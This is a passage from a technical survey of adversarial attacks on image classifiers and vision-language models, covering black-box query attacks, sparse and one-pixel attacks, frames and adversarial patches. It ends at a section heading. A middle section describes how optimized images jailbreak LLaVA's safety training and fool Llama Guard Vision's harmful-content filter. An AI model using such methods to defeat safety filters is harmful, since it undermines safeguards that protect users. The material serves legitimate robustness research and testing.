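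Suya and colleagues grouped 164 black-box attacks, published between 2014 and 2023, by what the attacker needs to have, whereas most earlier surveys had grouped such attacks by method. Their four axes are whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They classified a downloaded model by the data it was trained on.

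The table condenses their classification. "None" marks a combination for which they found no published attack.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top few scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the target's, or none; too little to train on | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
| Unlike the target's; enough to train on | None | None | None | None |
| Partly alike; too little to train on | Studied | None | None | Studied |
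| Partly alike; enough to train on | None | None | None | None |
| Alike; too little to train on | Studied | Studied | None | Studied |
| Alike; enough to train on | Studied | Studied | None | Studied |

Half of the 24 combinations are empty, though they describe realistic situations. Anyone can download a large set of photographs that only partly resembles a company's private training data. Commercial services often return scores for just the top few classes, but only one of the 164 attacks specifically addressed that case.

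Suya and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adapting Square Attack to targeted attacks in which the model returns only its top score. The target class may not appear in the model's output, so their version starts from a picture of that class and works back towards the original, as a decision-based attack does. It clearly beat the one existing attack and passed 30% success with up to 100,000 queries. But an attack that used only the label mostly did better. More information should never leave an attacker worse off, so the result shows that nobody had yet worked out how to use the score.

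Suya and colleagues also found that comparisons between attacks were often unfair. ODS-RGF uses substitute models to guide its queries, but the original paper compared it with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack access to substitutes too, simply by trying a transfer attack first and then running Square Attack only on the images where the transfer had failed.

| Attack | Uses substitutes | Success | Average queries |
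|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries. Query counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the attackers had the same substitute models. NIST writes that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This number is plausible for some settings, but as a general figure it covers attackers with very different resources.

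Suya and colleagues' last complaint is that researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, although a real attacker has no reason to count steps and may care a great deal about computing time. They instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images. When two variants of the iterative gradient sign method each took 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM looked slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same amount of time.

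Computing time on the attacker's machine also matters for query attacks. Among label-only attacks, one based on Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model to choose each query, did best when queries were scarce. RayS, a much simpler search, won by a wide margin on computing time. Someone paying for each call to a commercial service would therefore prefer the Bayesian attack, while someone with unlimited queries to a copy of the model sealed inside a secure chip would prefer RayS. This trade-off did not appear when all scores were available, as Square Attack beat the Bayesian method on both queries and time.

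Liu and colleagues have since examined the little-studied case where the attacker can query the model and also has some imperfect data. Their attacker computes gradients on a public reference model and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to represent those gradients with far fewer numbers. The attacker then draws random directions in the compressed space and expands them to full size before each query. The attacker's images can differ greatly from the target's training data. In one experiment, photographs of faces helped attack a bird species classifier.

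Adding the method to HopSkipJump reduced the median L2 size of the perturbation from 1.63 to about 1.07 on one ImageNet model and from 2.05 to about 1.4 on another. Adding it to Bandits, a score-based attack, reduced the median from 11.18 to about 2.7 in one setting and from 10.55 to about 4.0 in another.

Those gains are large, but they are measured against an attacker with no reference model, the kind of comparison Suya and colleagues warned about. The attacker's pictures for the ImageNet targets came from ImageNet's own validation set, so the face-and-bird experiment is better evidence that the method works with poorly matched data.

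### When part of the model is public

Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, complicate the division between white-box and black-box because developers often assemble them from separate parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a connecting layer passes to a language model. LLaVA, an open model, uses the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder frozen, leaving its parameters unchanged.

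Anyone who knows this can attack the encoder alone. Let E be the public encoder and z a picture of a speed-limit sign. The attacker alters the stop-sign photograph x to minimise

‖E(x′) − E(z)‖²

while keeping x′ within the usual limit of x. PGD works here without modification, because the attacker can compute the gradient of E. If the two embeddings end up close together, the language model receives almost the same input as it would for a speed-limit sign, and should describe one. The attacker never needs the language model's parameters. This is grey-box access: full knowledge of one component and none of the rest.

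Fox and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which Shayegani and others paired harmless-looking text with pictures optimized in the embedding space. The attack got past LLaVA's safety training in up to 91% of attempts without white-box access to its language model.

The attack depends on the provider having left the encoder unchanged. Meta, for example, updated the image encoder when it trained Llama 3.2 Vision. If a company did the same with a public encoder and kept the result private, the attacker would have only the older version and would again have to rely on transfer. Fox and colleagues cite one test of transfer to closed products, also from 2023, in which Dong and others fooled Google's Bard with 22% of their altered pictures, Bing Chat with 26%, GPT-4V with 45% and ERNIE Bot with 86%. We can't infer much about current systems from these rates, but the spread suggests that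 secrecy alone protected some products far better than others.

Attackers don't need such a workaround for open-weight models. Fox and colleagues ran PGD directly on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions about photographs. The figures are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Largest change per value | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 42.8 |
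| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama lost less accuracy, particularly under large changes, but the evidence is weak. Llama's starting score was 42.8%, while Meta reports 75.2% on the full set of questions. This gap suggests that something was wrong with the setup, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. Because Llama already got most answers wrong, its accuracy also had less room to fall.

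In the last row, the limit of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with anything, yet LLaVA still got half the questions right. Some questions can probably be guessed without seeing the image, and the scoring was lenient, accepting any answer that contained a human answer or formed part of one. The attack also took only 30 steps and aimed to raise the model's loss, not to produce a particular wrong answer. In earlier white-box work that Fox and colleagues review, Bailey and others made a LLaVA model produce outputs of their choosing more than 80% of the time. The modest drops in the table therefore seem to be due more to a fairly weak attack than to a robust model.

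### How realistic are white-box attacks?

Giulivi and colleagues argue that white-box attacks pose no serious threat to production systems, because providers hide their models. Morimoto and colleagues similarly observe that the code and architecture of many commercial systems are undisclosed, so an attacker has to use black-box methods. NIST agrees that black-box attacks are the most practical, but recommends studying white-box attacks as well because they test a system against the worst-case attacker.

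These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Giulivi and colleagues are predicting who will attack, while NIST wants to know how much a model can withstand. A provider who tests only with black-box attacks learns how well current search methods work without access to the model's parameters. That result may no longer hold if someone develops a better search method or the parameters leak.

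The worst-case argument requires a strong attack, and Fox and colleagues' experiment shows how easily a white-box test can fall short. Some defences also make the gradient useless without making the model safer, which is known as gradient masking. PGD then fails, but Square Attack may succeed because it doesn't use gradients. An attacker who has the parameters can also run black-box attacks, so a worst-case test should include them.

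Providers also hide their models less often than they used to. Meta has released the weights of Llama 3.2 Vision and of Llama Guard Vision, a filter meant to catch harmful exchanges with that model. Fox and colleagues report that PGD, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, raised the filter's rate of misclassifying harmful content from 21% to 70%. An attacker can prepare such an image on their own computer for use against any product that runs the released filter unchanged.

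NIST generally defines white-box knowledge as including the training data, and it classifies an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as grey-box. By that definition, most attacks on open-weight models are grey-box. The distinction makes little difference for evasion, however, because PGD doesn't use the training data. NIST's section on white-box evasion requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters.

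Giulivi and colleagues' argument still holds for a product whose components are all private, but even there it rules out only the direct computation of gradients. An attacker with decent substitute models and access to the scores might need little more than the 117 queries that Suya and colleagues recorded. A provider can make this harder by returning only labels or limiting queries.

Real attackers may not go to that trouble. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector that examines images of web pages and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, Apruzzese and others identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using any optimization.

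## How much of the image may change

An attack can be limited in how many pixels it changes, how far it moves each pixel's values, and what shape the changed pixels form. Most attacks leave at least one of these unrestricted. A full-image attacker usually limits only how far the values move, while a patch attacker limits the number of pixels and their shape but lets them take any colour. Because attacks can limit different things, it is hard to say which of two attacks changes the image more.

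### Four norms and two attacks

An Lp norm reduces a whole perturbation to one number. Machado and colleagues and Jere and colleagues describe the same four norms. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes to the individual values, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

- L0 is the number of changes that are not zero;
- L1 is the sum of their sizes, Σ|dᵢ|;
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σdᵢ²);
- L∞ is the largest single change, max|dᵢ|.

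(Strictly speaking, L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.)

Some papers measure L0 by counting changed pixels, and others by counting changed color values. Croce and colleagues warn that results for the two are not directly comparable. In an RGB image, a limit of 50 pixels lets the attacker change up to 150 values, three times as many as a limit of 50 values.

The table compares a 20-by-20 patch of any colours with a full-image attack that changes every value by 8/255. If n values each change by ε, the L1 norm of the change is nε and the L2 norm is √n·ε.

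| Norm | Every value moved by 8/255 | 20-by-20 patch |
|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 50,176 | 400 |
| L1 | about 4,722 | at most 1,200 |
| L2 | about 12.2 | at most 34.6 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | at most 1 |

The patch causes the maximum change only if every value under it was 0 or 1 and the attacker flips them all. A value of 0.5 can change by at most 0.5.

The patch is the smaller change by L0 and L1 but can be the larger one by L2 and L∞, so which attack counts as smaller can depend on the norm. A limit on one norm may also allow both full-image and partial-image attacks. For example, under an L2 limit of 12.2, the attacker can move every value by 8/255, or can flip all three colour values of 49 pixels from one extreme to the other and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

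L1 helps explain why partial-image attackers usually want the full colour range. The earlier estimate assumed that the loss rises by an average of 0.005 per unit of change, so the total rise is 0.005 times L1. If the attacker could change only 400 pixels, by 8/255 in each colour channel, L1 would be about 38 and the loss would rise by 0.19. The probability of "stop" would fall from 0.70 to about 0.58, which is not enough. At full range the same estimate gives a rise of up to 6, although the linear approximation is poor for changes that large.

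### Writing the limits with a mask

The mask formula given earlier keeps the three limits apart. In Jere and colleagues' notation it is:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here δ is the attacker's pattern, called v earlier, and not the perturbation itself.

The number of ones in m limits how many pixels change. The permitted size of δ − x limits how far they change, and the set of masks the attacker may choose from limits the shape. These are the usual settings for the stop-sign photograph:

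| Attack | Pixels changed | Change per value | Masks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image | Up to 50,176 | Up to ε | All ones |
| Sparse | Up to k | Full range | Any with at most k ones |
| Patch, 20 by 20 | 400 | Full range | Squares |
| Scratch | Up to k | Full range | Thin lines or curves |
| Frame, 2 pixels wide | 1,776 | Full range | The border only |

### Scattered pixels and squares

A 20-by-20 square fits into the photograph in 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions. An attacker who may change any 400 pixels has more than 10^1010 sets to choose from, including all of these squares. With a perfect search, this attacker could therefore never do worse than one restricted to a square.

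In practice, an attack does much better when it can change pixels anywhere in the image than when it is confined to a patch. Croce and colleagues attacked two ImageNet classifiers, a VGG and a ResNet, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. Changing 50 pixels anywhere succeeded on 97.6% of pictures for the VGG and 94.6% for the ResNet. Their patch attack, Patch-RS, changed 400 pixels and succeeded on 87.8% and 79.5%.

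Having to choose which pixels to change makes the search harder. No one can try 10^1010 sets, and a mask of zeros and ones has no gradient. But the attacker only needs a set that works, not the best one, and can improve a set piece by piece. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model of a 1,024-pixel picture in which 50 pixels would help the attack. The attacker may change 20 pixels, and at least 10 of them must be helpful. If they draw a new random set each time, at most about one set in 70 million works. If they swap one random pixel at a time and keep only the swaps that lower the margin, they need about 300 steps on average.

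In the model, each helpful pixel contributes the same amount regardless of the others. This is not exactly true of real networks, but the paper's measurements suggest that it is close. The effect of swapping two pixels was close to the sum of the effects of removing one and adding the other, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00.

Attacks that change scattered pixels are also hard to carry out on real objects. Giulivi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible to place many separate marks on one in exactly the right relative positions.

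### Choosing pixels by gradient

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an early sparse attack that is white-box and targeted. The attacker computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class score changes with each input value. They use it to build a saliency map, which ranks the input values by how much changing them would raise the target class's score relative to the other classes. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, the attacker then changes the highest-ranked pixels, computes a new map, and repeats until the model gives the target class or the permitted number of pixels runs out.

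On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the input values on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels. Each attack took less than a second. JSMA takes a lot of computation on larger problems because the Jacobian needs a gradient for every class, which means 10 for digits and 1,000 for ImageNet. When Croce and colleagues tested JSMA on ImageNet, they replaced these gradients with the single gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

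*SparseFool* (2018) introduced a white-box attack that changes few values by keeping the L1 norm of the perturbation small. The attacker treats the decision boundary near the picture as flat and looks for the perturbation with the smallest L1 norm that crosses it. Suppose the weighted sum of the changes must reach 0.4 to cross the boundary, and two values have weights of 0.5 and 0.25 (invented figures). Changing only the first value requires a change of 0.8. Changing both equally requires 0.53 each, or 1.07 in total, so changing one value gives the smallest L1 norm. Changing both, by 0.64 and 0.32, would give the smallest L2 norm. If the first value reaches the end of its range before the picture crosses the boundary, the attacker moves on to the value with the next largest weight. The boundary isn't really flat, so the attacker repeats the procedure from the new picture.

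According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), SparseFool changed 0.21% of an ImageNet picture's pixels on average and took seven seconds. That would be about 105 pixels of the stop-sign photograph. On handwritten digits it needed 2.9 times fewer changes than JSMA and ran 4.7 times faster. In the same paper's control test, changing similar numbers of randomly chosen values in the ImageNet pictures fooled the networks far less often, so the choice of pixels mattered as well as their number.

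### Choosing pixels by trial

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits the attacker to changing a single pixel. The attacker reads the model's scores and searches by differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates at once. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for position and three for colour. The attacker starts with 400 candidates and in each round creates 400 more by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the scores closer to the attacker's goal. The search stops after at most 100 rounds, so one attempt can take up to 40,400 queries.

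The results depend heavily on the pictures. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, 32 pixels wide and high, in ten classes. On a version from the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures, changing one pixel fooled the network on 63.5% to 72.9% of pictures, depending on the network. For these pictures, Su and colleagues tried each of the nine wrong classes separately and counted an untargeted success if any attempt worked. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, where the attack was also more restricted, the rates were 22.6% to 35.2%. On ImageNet, changing one pixel fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of pictures.

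A one-pixel limit is less extreme on small pictures than it sounds, because one pixel is as large a share of a CIFAR-10 picture as 49 pixels are of the stop-sign photograph.

Changing fewer pixels does not always make an attack harder to see. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes an attack that changes five pixels but limits the size of each change, which averages 19.39 brightness steps per colour channel. The altered pictures often looked as good as those from the one-pixel attack, or better.

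A CIFAR-10 picture is small enough for the attacker to try every pixel. If each colour channel is either 0 or 1, a pixel has eight possible colours, and testing all of them at all 1,024 positions takes 8,192 queries. CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, begins this way. It then ranks the single-pixel changes by effect and tries combinations of promising ones. For the stop-sign photograph, however, the single-pixel tests alone take 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 queries. With the settings that Croce and colleagues used for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the combinations take another 200,000.

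The any-pixel version of Sparse-RS skips the ranking:

1. The attacker picks k pixels at random and gives each one of the eight extreme colours, also at random.
2. They restore some of these pixels to their original colours and change the same number of new ones, again with random colours.
3. They query the model and keep the swap if the margin loss falls. Otherwise they undo it.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

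For k = 50, the attacker starts by swapping seven or eight pixels at a time and ends by swapping one at a time. The attacker always uses all 50 pixels, because the aim is to succeed within the limit rather than to find the smallest possible change.

Croce and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network misclassified after the attack. This includes the roughly one in four that it got wrong before the attack, so 40% indicates a weak attack.

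| Attack | Access | Limit | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, adapted | White-box | 50 pixels | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| PGD₀ | White-box | 50 pixels | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| CornerSearch | Black-box, 600,000 queries | 50 pixels | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| Sparse-RS, any-pixel | Black-box, 10,000 queries | 50 pixels | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| SparseFool | White-box | 50 values | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| Sparse-RS | Black-box, 10,000 queries | 50 values | 92.8 | 88.8 |

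PGD₀ is projected gradient descent with a different projection, which keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and restores the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SparseFool and CornerSearch, which try to minimise the size of the change, because Croce and colleagues scored them on success within a fixed limit. They also could run CornerSearch on only 100 pictures, compared with 500 for most of the other attacks.

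The methods differed more in targeted attacks. Allowed to change 150 pixels and make up to 100,000 queries, the any-pixel attack produced a randomly chosen class for 98.2% of pictures on VGG and 95.6% on ResNet. PGD₀ succeeded on 62.8% and 67.8%, and CornerSearch on only 3% and 2%, even with 450,000 queries.

### Why knowing the gradient helped so little

It is odd that random swaps beat attackers who could see the whole model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* offers an explanation. The gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but a sparse attacker moves each pixel as far as it will go. If g is the gradient of the margin at one pixel and v is the change to that pixel, then:

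|actual change in margin − g·v| ≤ λC/2

Here C is the number of colour channels, and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes. The bound follows from the more general bound λ‖v‖²/2, which grows with the square of the change. For a single pixel, moving each value by 8/255 instead of 1 makes the predicted effect about 32 times smaller but the error bound about 1,000 times smaller. The gradient is therefore more reliable in a full-image attack.

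The paper measured how accurately the gradient predicted the effects of pixel changes partway through an attack. On nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist full-image attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. The gradient was more useful for choosing a pixel's colour. On the ImageNet models, its sign picked the best of the eight extreme colours in 15% to 23% of cases, against 12.5% by chance. It was also better at predicting which changed pixels the attacker could restore without undoing the attack.

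The attack built on these measurements, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), works like Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to suggest swaps. The attacker still keeps a swap only if it improves the loss. Without that rule, the model's accuracy under attack was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

The paper compares GRS with Sparse-RS and with sparse PGD (sPGD), a newer white-box attack. According to *SegPAR* (2026), which extends label-only sparse attacks to models that label every part of a picture, sPGD splits the perturbation into magnitudes and a location mask. It replaces the mask's zeros and ones with continuous numbers that gradient steps can adjust, and keeps the top k pixels. Sparse-AutoAttack, the current standard test, runs two variants of sPGD along with Sparse-RS and counts a picture as fooled if any of the three succeeds. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that the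 model still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model | Pixels | sPGD, better variant | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 20 | 23.9 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| | 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| XCiT, trained to resist L∞ attacks | 20 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 46.1 | 44.6 |
| | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
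| | 100 | 15.8 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 14.5 |

Random search therefore no longer generally beats the best white-box attacks. Its lead in 2020 was partly due to the weakness of the white-box attacks available then. GRS matches or beats Sparse-AutoAttack in most of the paper's tests with less than half the maximum computation, though these results come from its developers.

Testing only with sPGD can greatly overestimate the robustness of models trained against it, so a gradient-free search is still needed. When the attack could change 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, two such models still classified 75.0% and 80.5% of pictures correctly under the stronger sPGD variant. Under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, they classified only 35.2% and 61.4% correctly.

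Resistance to full-image attacks also transferred poorly to attacks that change only a few pixels. The nine CIFAR-10 models trained for it classified only 3.1% to 11.8% of pictures correctly after GRS changed 20 pixels, about 2% of each picture. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) had already observed that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

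Attacks that change only a few pixels may still be easy to detect. *USAD* (2026), a study of detection methods, used Sparse-PGD to change between 10 and 100 pixels. Two of its methods reached a detection power of 1.000, the maximum, in nearly every setting. An attacker who also designed the perturbation to evade the detector might do better.

### Adversarial frames

In a frame attack, the mask is fixed in advance and covers only the border, so the attacker searches only for colours. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, had in mind someone who wants to get a forbidden video past a website's filter without spoiling it for viewers. They also proposed the terms "fully-affecting" and "partially-affecting" attacks, which correspond closely to full-image and partial-image attacks.

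Żołna and colleagues' original method adds a thin coloured frame around the picture and leaves every original pixel unchanged. The picture gets larger, so a norm can't measure a pixel-by-pixel difference. They also tested a version that covers the outermost pixels instead, which fits the mask formula. Both are universal white-box attacks that use a single frame for all pictures. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 76.13% without a frame.

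| Frame | 1 pixel wide | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours, added outside | 70.13 | 67.63 | 68.36 | 67.25 |
| Adversarial, added outside | 10.53 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial, covering the border | 43.78 | 3.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

A frame of random noise lowers the model's accuracy by only a few points, so most of the damage from an adversarial frame comes from its pattern. The model classified most of the framed pictures as "maypole". Żołna and colleagues suspect this is because maypoles are so colourful.

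Croce and colleagues computed a separate frame for each picture, two pixels wide and running around its edge. The frame contains 224² − 220² = 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the picture (the paper gives 1,176, apparently a misprint). The attack succeeded on every picture when it used the gradient. When it used only scores and 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 90.2% of pictures for VGG and 94.0% for ResNet. Both rates are slightly below those for 50 pixels placed anywhere, though the frame has about 35 times as many pixels. But the frame doesn't cover any of the stop sign unless the sign reaches the edge of the photograph.

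### Does a contained change need the L0 norm?

As noted earlier, a limit on L0 does not keep the changed pixels together. Giulivi and colleagues measure their scratches with L0 because they consider it "the only metric enabling spatially contained perturbations", but they also say that unstructured L0 attacks are not contained. Their method keeps the scratch on the sign by adding a separate condition that no pixel may change outside a mapped target region.

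An attack can also be confined to part of the image without an L0 limit. For example, an attacker can fix the mask as a 20-by-20 square and limit the perturbation inside it to an L∞ norm of at most 8/255. The invisible patches mentioned earlier are faint changes confined to one region. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise limits the number of changed pixels or groups of pixels while controlling how far each pixel changes. Croce and colleagues apply search methods designed for L∞ attacks directly to their patches and frames, although they set the L∞ limit to 1, which allows any colour. Even Giulivi and colleagues' own survey of earlier work lists a method for computing universal patches among the L∞ attacks.

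It is true, more narrowly, that L0 is the only one of the four norms that can by itself force most pixels to stay exactly as they were. Any positive limit on L1, L2 or L∞ allows a tiny change to every pixel. A strict L∞ limit inside a small mask also removes most of the attack's strength, as the estimated rise of 0.19 in the loss showed. Most contained attacks therefore use the full colour range, and L0 is the natural way to measure them.

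## Patch attacks

A patch attacker has to find a pattern for the patch and a place to put it. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute the pattern from gradients, while one who sees only the model's output scores or text has to find both the pattern and the place by trial and error.

### One patch for any picture

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that an attacker could put in almost any scene to make a classifier report a chosen class, such as "toaster". They assumed that the attacker would not know the scene in advance, so they could not fit the pattern to one photograph. Instead, they looked for the patch p that does best on average:

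p̂ = arg maxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here ŷ is the target class. The operator A rotates and resizes the patch as t specifies, then pastes it over the picture x at location l. E is the average over random pictures, locations and transformations.

Each part of this average removes something the attacker would otherwise have to control. Averaging over pictures stops the pattern from relying on a particular background, which makes the patch universal. Averaging over locations lets it work anywhere in the frame, and averaging over transformations lets it work when it is nearer, farther away or tilted. This tolerance has limits, and Brown and colleagues advise anyone who prints their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

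The general technique, expectation over transformation, comes from Athalye and others, who used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle. An attacker would need it because ordinary adversarial noise loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes, as *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains.

The attacker can't compute the average over every possible scene, so they estimate it by sampling. At each step, they draw pictures, locations, angles and sizes at random, paste the patch in, compute the gradient of the target's log probability with respect to the patch's pixels, and use it to adjust the patch. *DPatch* (2018), which extends patches to object detectors, credits this random placement during training for the patch's robustness to shifting, scaling and rotation.

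The logarithm in the formula also penalises complete failures heavily. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.99 in half of all scenes and 0.01 in the other half, while a second gives it 0.45 in every scene. The first has the higher average probability (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average log probability (about −0.8 against −2.3), so the attacker would choose the second. With 1,000 classes sharing the total probability, 0.45 is usually enough to make "toaster" the top prediction.

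Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They computed some patches on a single network and others on all five together, and tested them on the same networks. For a black-box test, they computed a patch on four networks and tried it on the fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 pictures, with the patch at a random location. An ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective than the computed patches, so the attack does more than show the classifier a toaster.

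The patches had to be large. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, interpret Brown and colleagues' results as about 90% success for white-box patches covering about 10% of the picture, which on the stop-sign photograph is a square about 71 pixels wide. Brown and colleagues also disguised a patch as a tie-dyed peace sign by keeping its colours close to a tie-dye pattern. Karmon and colleagues estimate that this patch had to cover about 35% of the picture for similar success. In the black-box test, success on the fifth network was not high when the patch covered less than 10% of the picture, according to Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) in *PatchAttack*.

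Later researchers have kept using the method. For example, the benchmark dataset *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) uses it to make patches that work on different images and transfer to different models.

### Small patches away from the object

Karmon and colleagues asked how small a patch could be and still work without covering the main object. They placed a square of 42 by 42 pixels near a corner of 299-by-299-pixel images, covering about 2% of the area. This placement leaves the object visible, so a wrong answer is harder to attribute to hidden information than it would be with a patch over the middle of a stop sign, which might work by hiding the word "STOP".

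Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 by raising the target class's logit while lowering that of the class that currently scored highest. They kept every patch value between 0 and 1 in the "image domain" but let values go beyond that range in the "network domain", which they compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. An ordinary image file cannot store a colour brighter than white, and a printer cannot print one, so an attacker using such values would have to alter the data after the software has read the file. Results with unrestricted values are therefore better evidence about the network than about practical attacks.

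When patch values were unrestricted and each picture and position had its own patch, the classifier ranked the target class first in 91% of attempts, and in 79% of attempts it did so with at least 90% confidence. But moving a patch by a single pixel brought back the original class with high confidence.

Karmon and colleagues then computed patches for 14 target classes, this time averaging over 100 pictures and random positions. Unlike Brown and colleagues, they did not vary the angle or size. They tested the patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures:

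| Result | Unrestricted values | Displayable values |
|---|---|---|
| Target class on top | 89% | 74.1% |
| Target class on top with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Original class no longer on top | 100% | 78.9% |

The success rate varied widely with the target class. With pixel values limited to the displayable range, the "baseball" patch worked on 98% of attempts with banana pictures, while the "volcano" patch worked on 6%. Karmon and colleagues suspect that classes with a distinctive overall structure, such as volcanoes, are harder to imitate in a small square than classes with distinctive local detail.

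Karmon and colleagues also questioned Brown and colleagues' explanation of why patches work. Brown and colleagues believed that a classifier learns to find the most salient item because it has to give one label to a picture with many things in it, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by using gradients to change the whole attacked picture until the network returned to the right class. If the network had been responding only to the patch, most of the changes should have fallen inside it. Many fell outside, and in some pictures few fell inside it.

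The gradient is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows where small changes would help, which need not be where the error came from. A pattern could dominate the network's answer even if small changes to the pattern barely affect that answer. The network classified these pictures differently before the patch was added, so the patch must have caused the error, whatever the gradient shows.

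### Searching for the best position

Even an attacker with the model's parameters cannot get the best patch position directly from a gradient, because the mask contains only zeros and ones. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) combines gradient steps with trial moves. After each update to the colours, the attacker tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, then makes the move that raises the loss most, or leaves the patch in place if no move raises it. The four trials increase the number of forward passes per step from one to five.

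Rao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 with 8-by-8-pixel patches on 32-by-32-pixel images, covering 6.25% of the area. Each patch was untargeted, made for one image, and kept outside the central 10-by-10 square. On CIFAR-10, the position hardly mattered, since a patch fixed near the top left corner already produced an error rate of 99.9%. On a German traffic sign dataset, the fixed patch produced an error rate of only 12.5%, but random positions raised it to 95.4% and searching for a position to 98.8%.

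The jump from 12.5% to 95.4% is partly due to how Rao and colleagues scored the attacks. They gave each attack 33 attempts per picture and kept the worst result for the model. The fixed patch stayed in the same spot for all 33 attempts, while the "random" patch could try 33 different spots. Random placement was therefore a crude search for a good position, and moving the patch deliberately added only 3.4 percentage points. The pictures also show the signs in close-up, so a patch outside the central square can still cover part of the sign, which may have contributed to some of the successes.

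A patch made for one image is stronger than a universal one. On CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues' image-specific patches raised the error rate to 100%, while a universal patch aimed at a single class raised it to 74.8%.

The white-box results below are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Rao and colleagues' figures also include images that the network misclassified without a patch (9.7% of CIFAR-10 and 2.7% of the traffic signs).

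| Attack | Network | Share of picture | Patch has to work on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Five ImageNet classifiers | About 10% | Any picture, position, angle and size | About 90%, targeted |
| Karmon and colleagues, unrestricted values | Inception v3 | 2% | One picture and position | 91%, targeted |
| Karmon and colleagues, displayable values | Inception v3 | 2% | Any picture | 74.1%, targeted |
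| Rao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 6.25% | One picture | 100% error, untargeted |
| Rao and colleagues, traffic signs | ResNet-20 | 6.25% | One picture | 98.8% error, untargeted |

### Building a patch from scores

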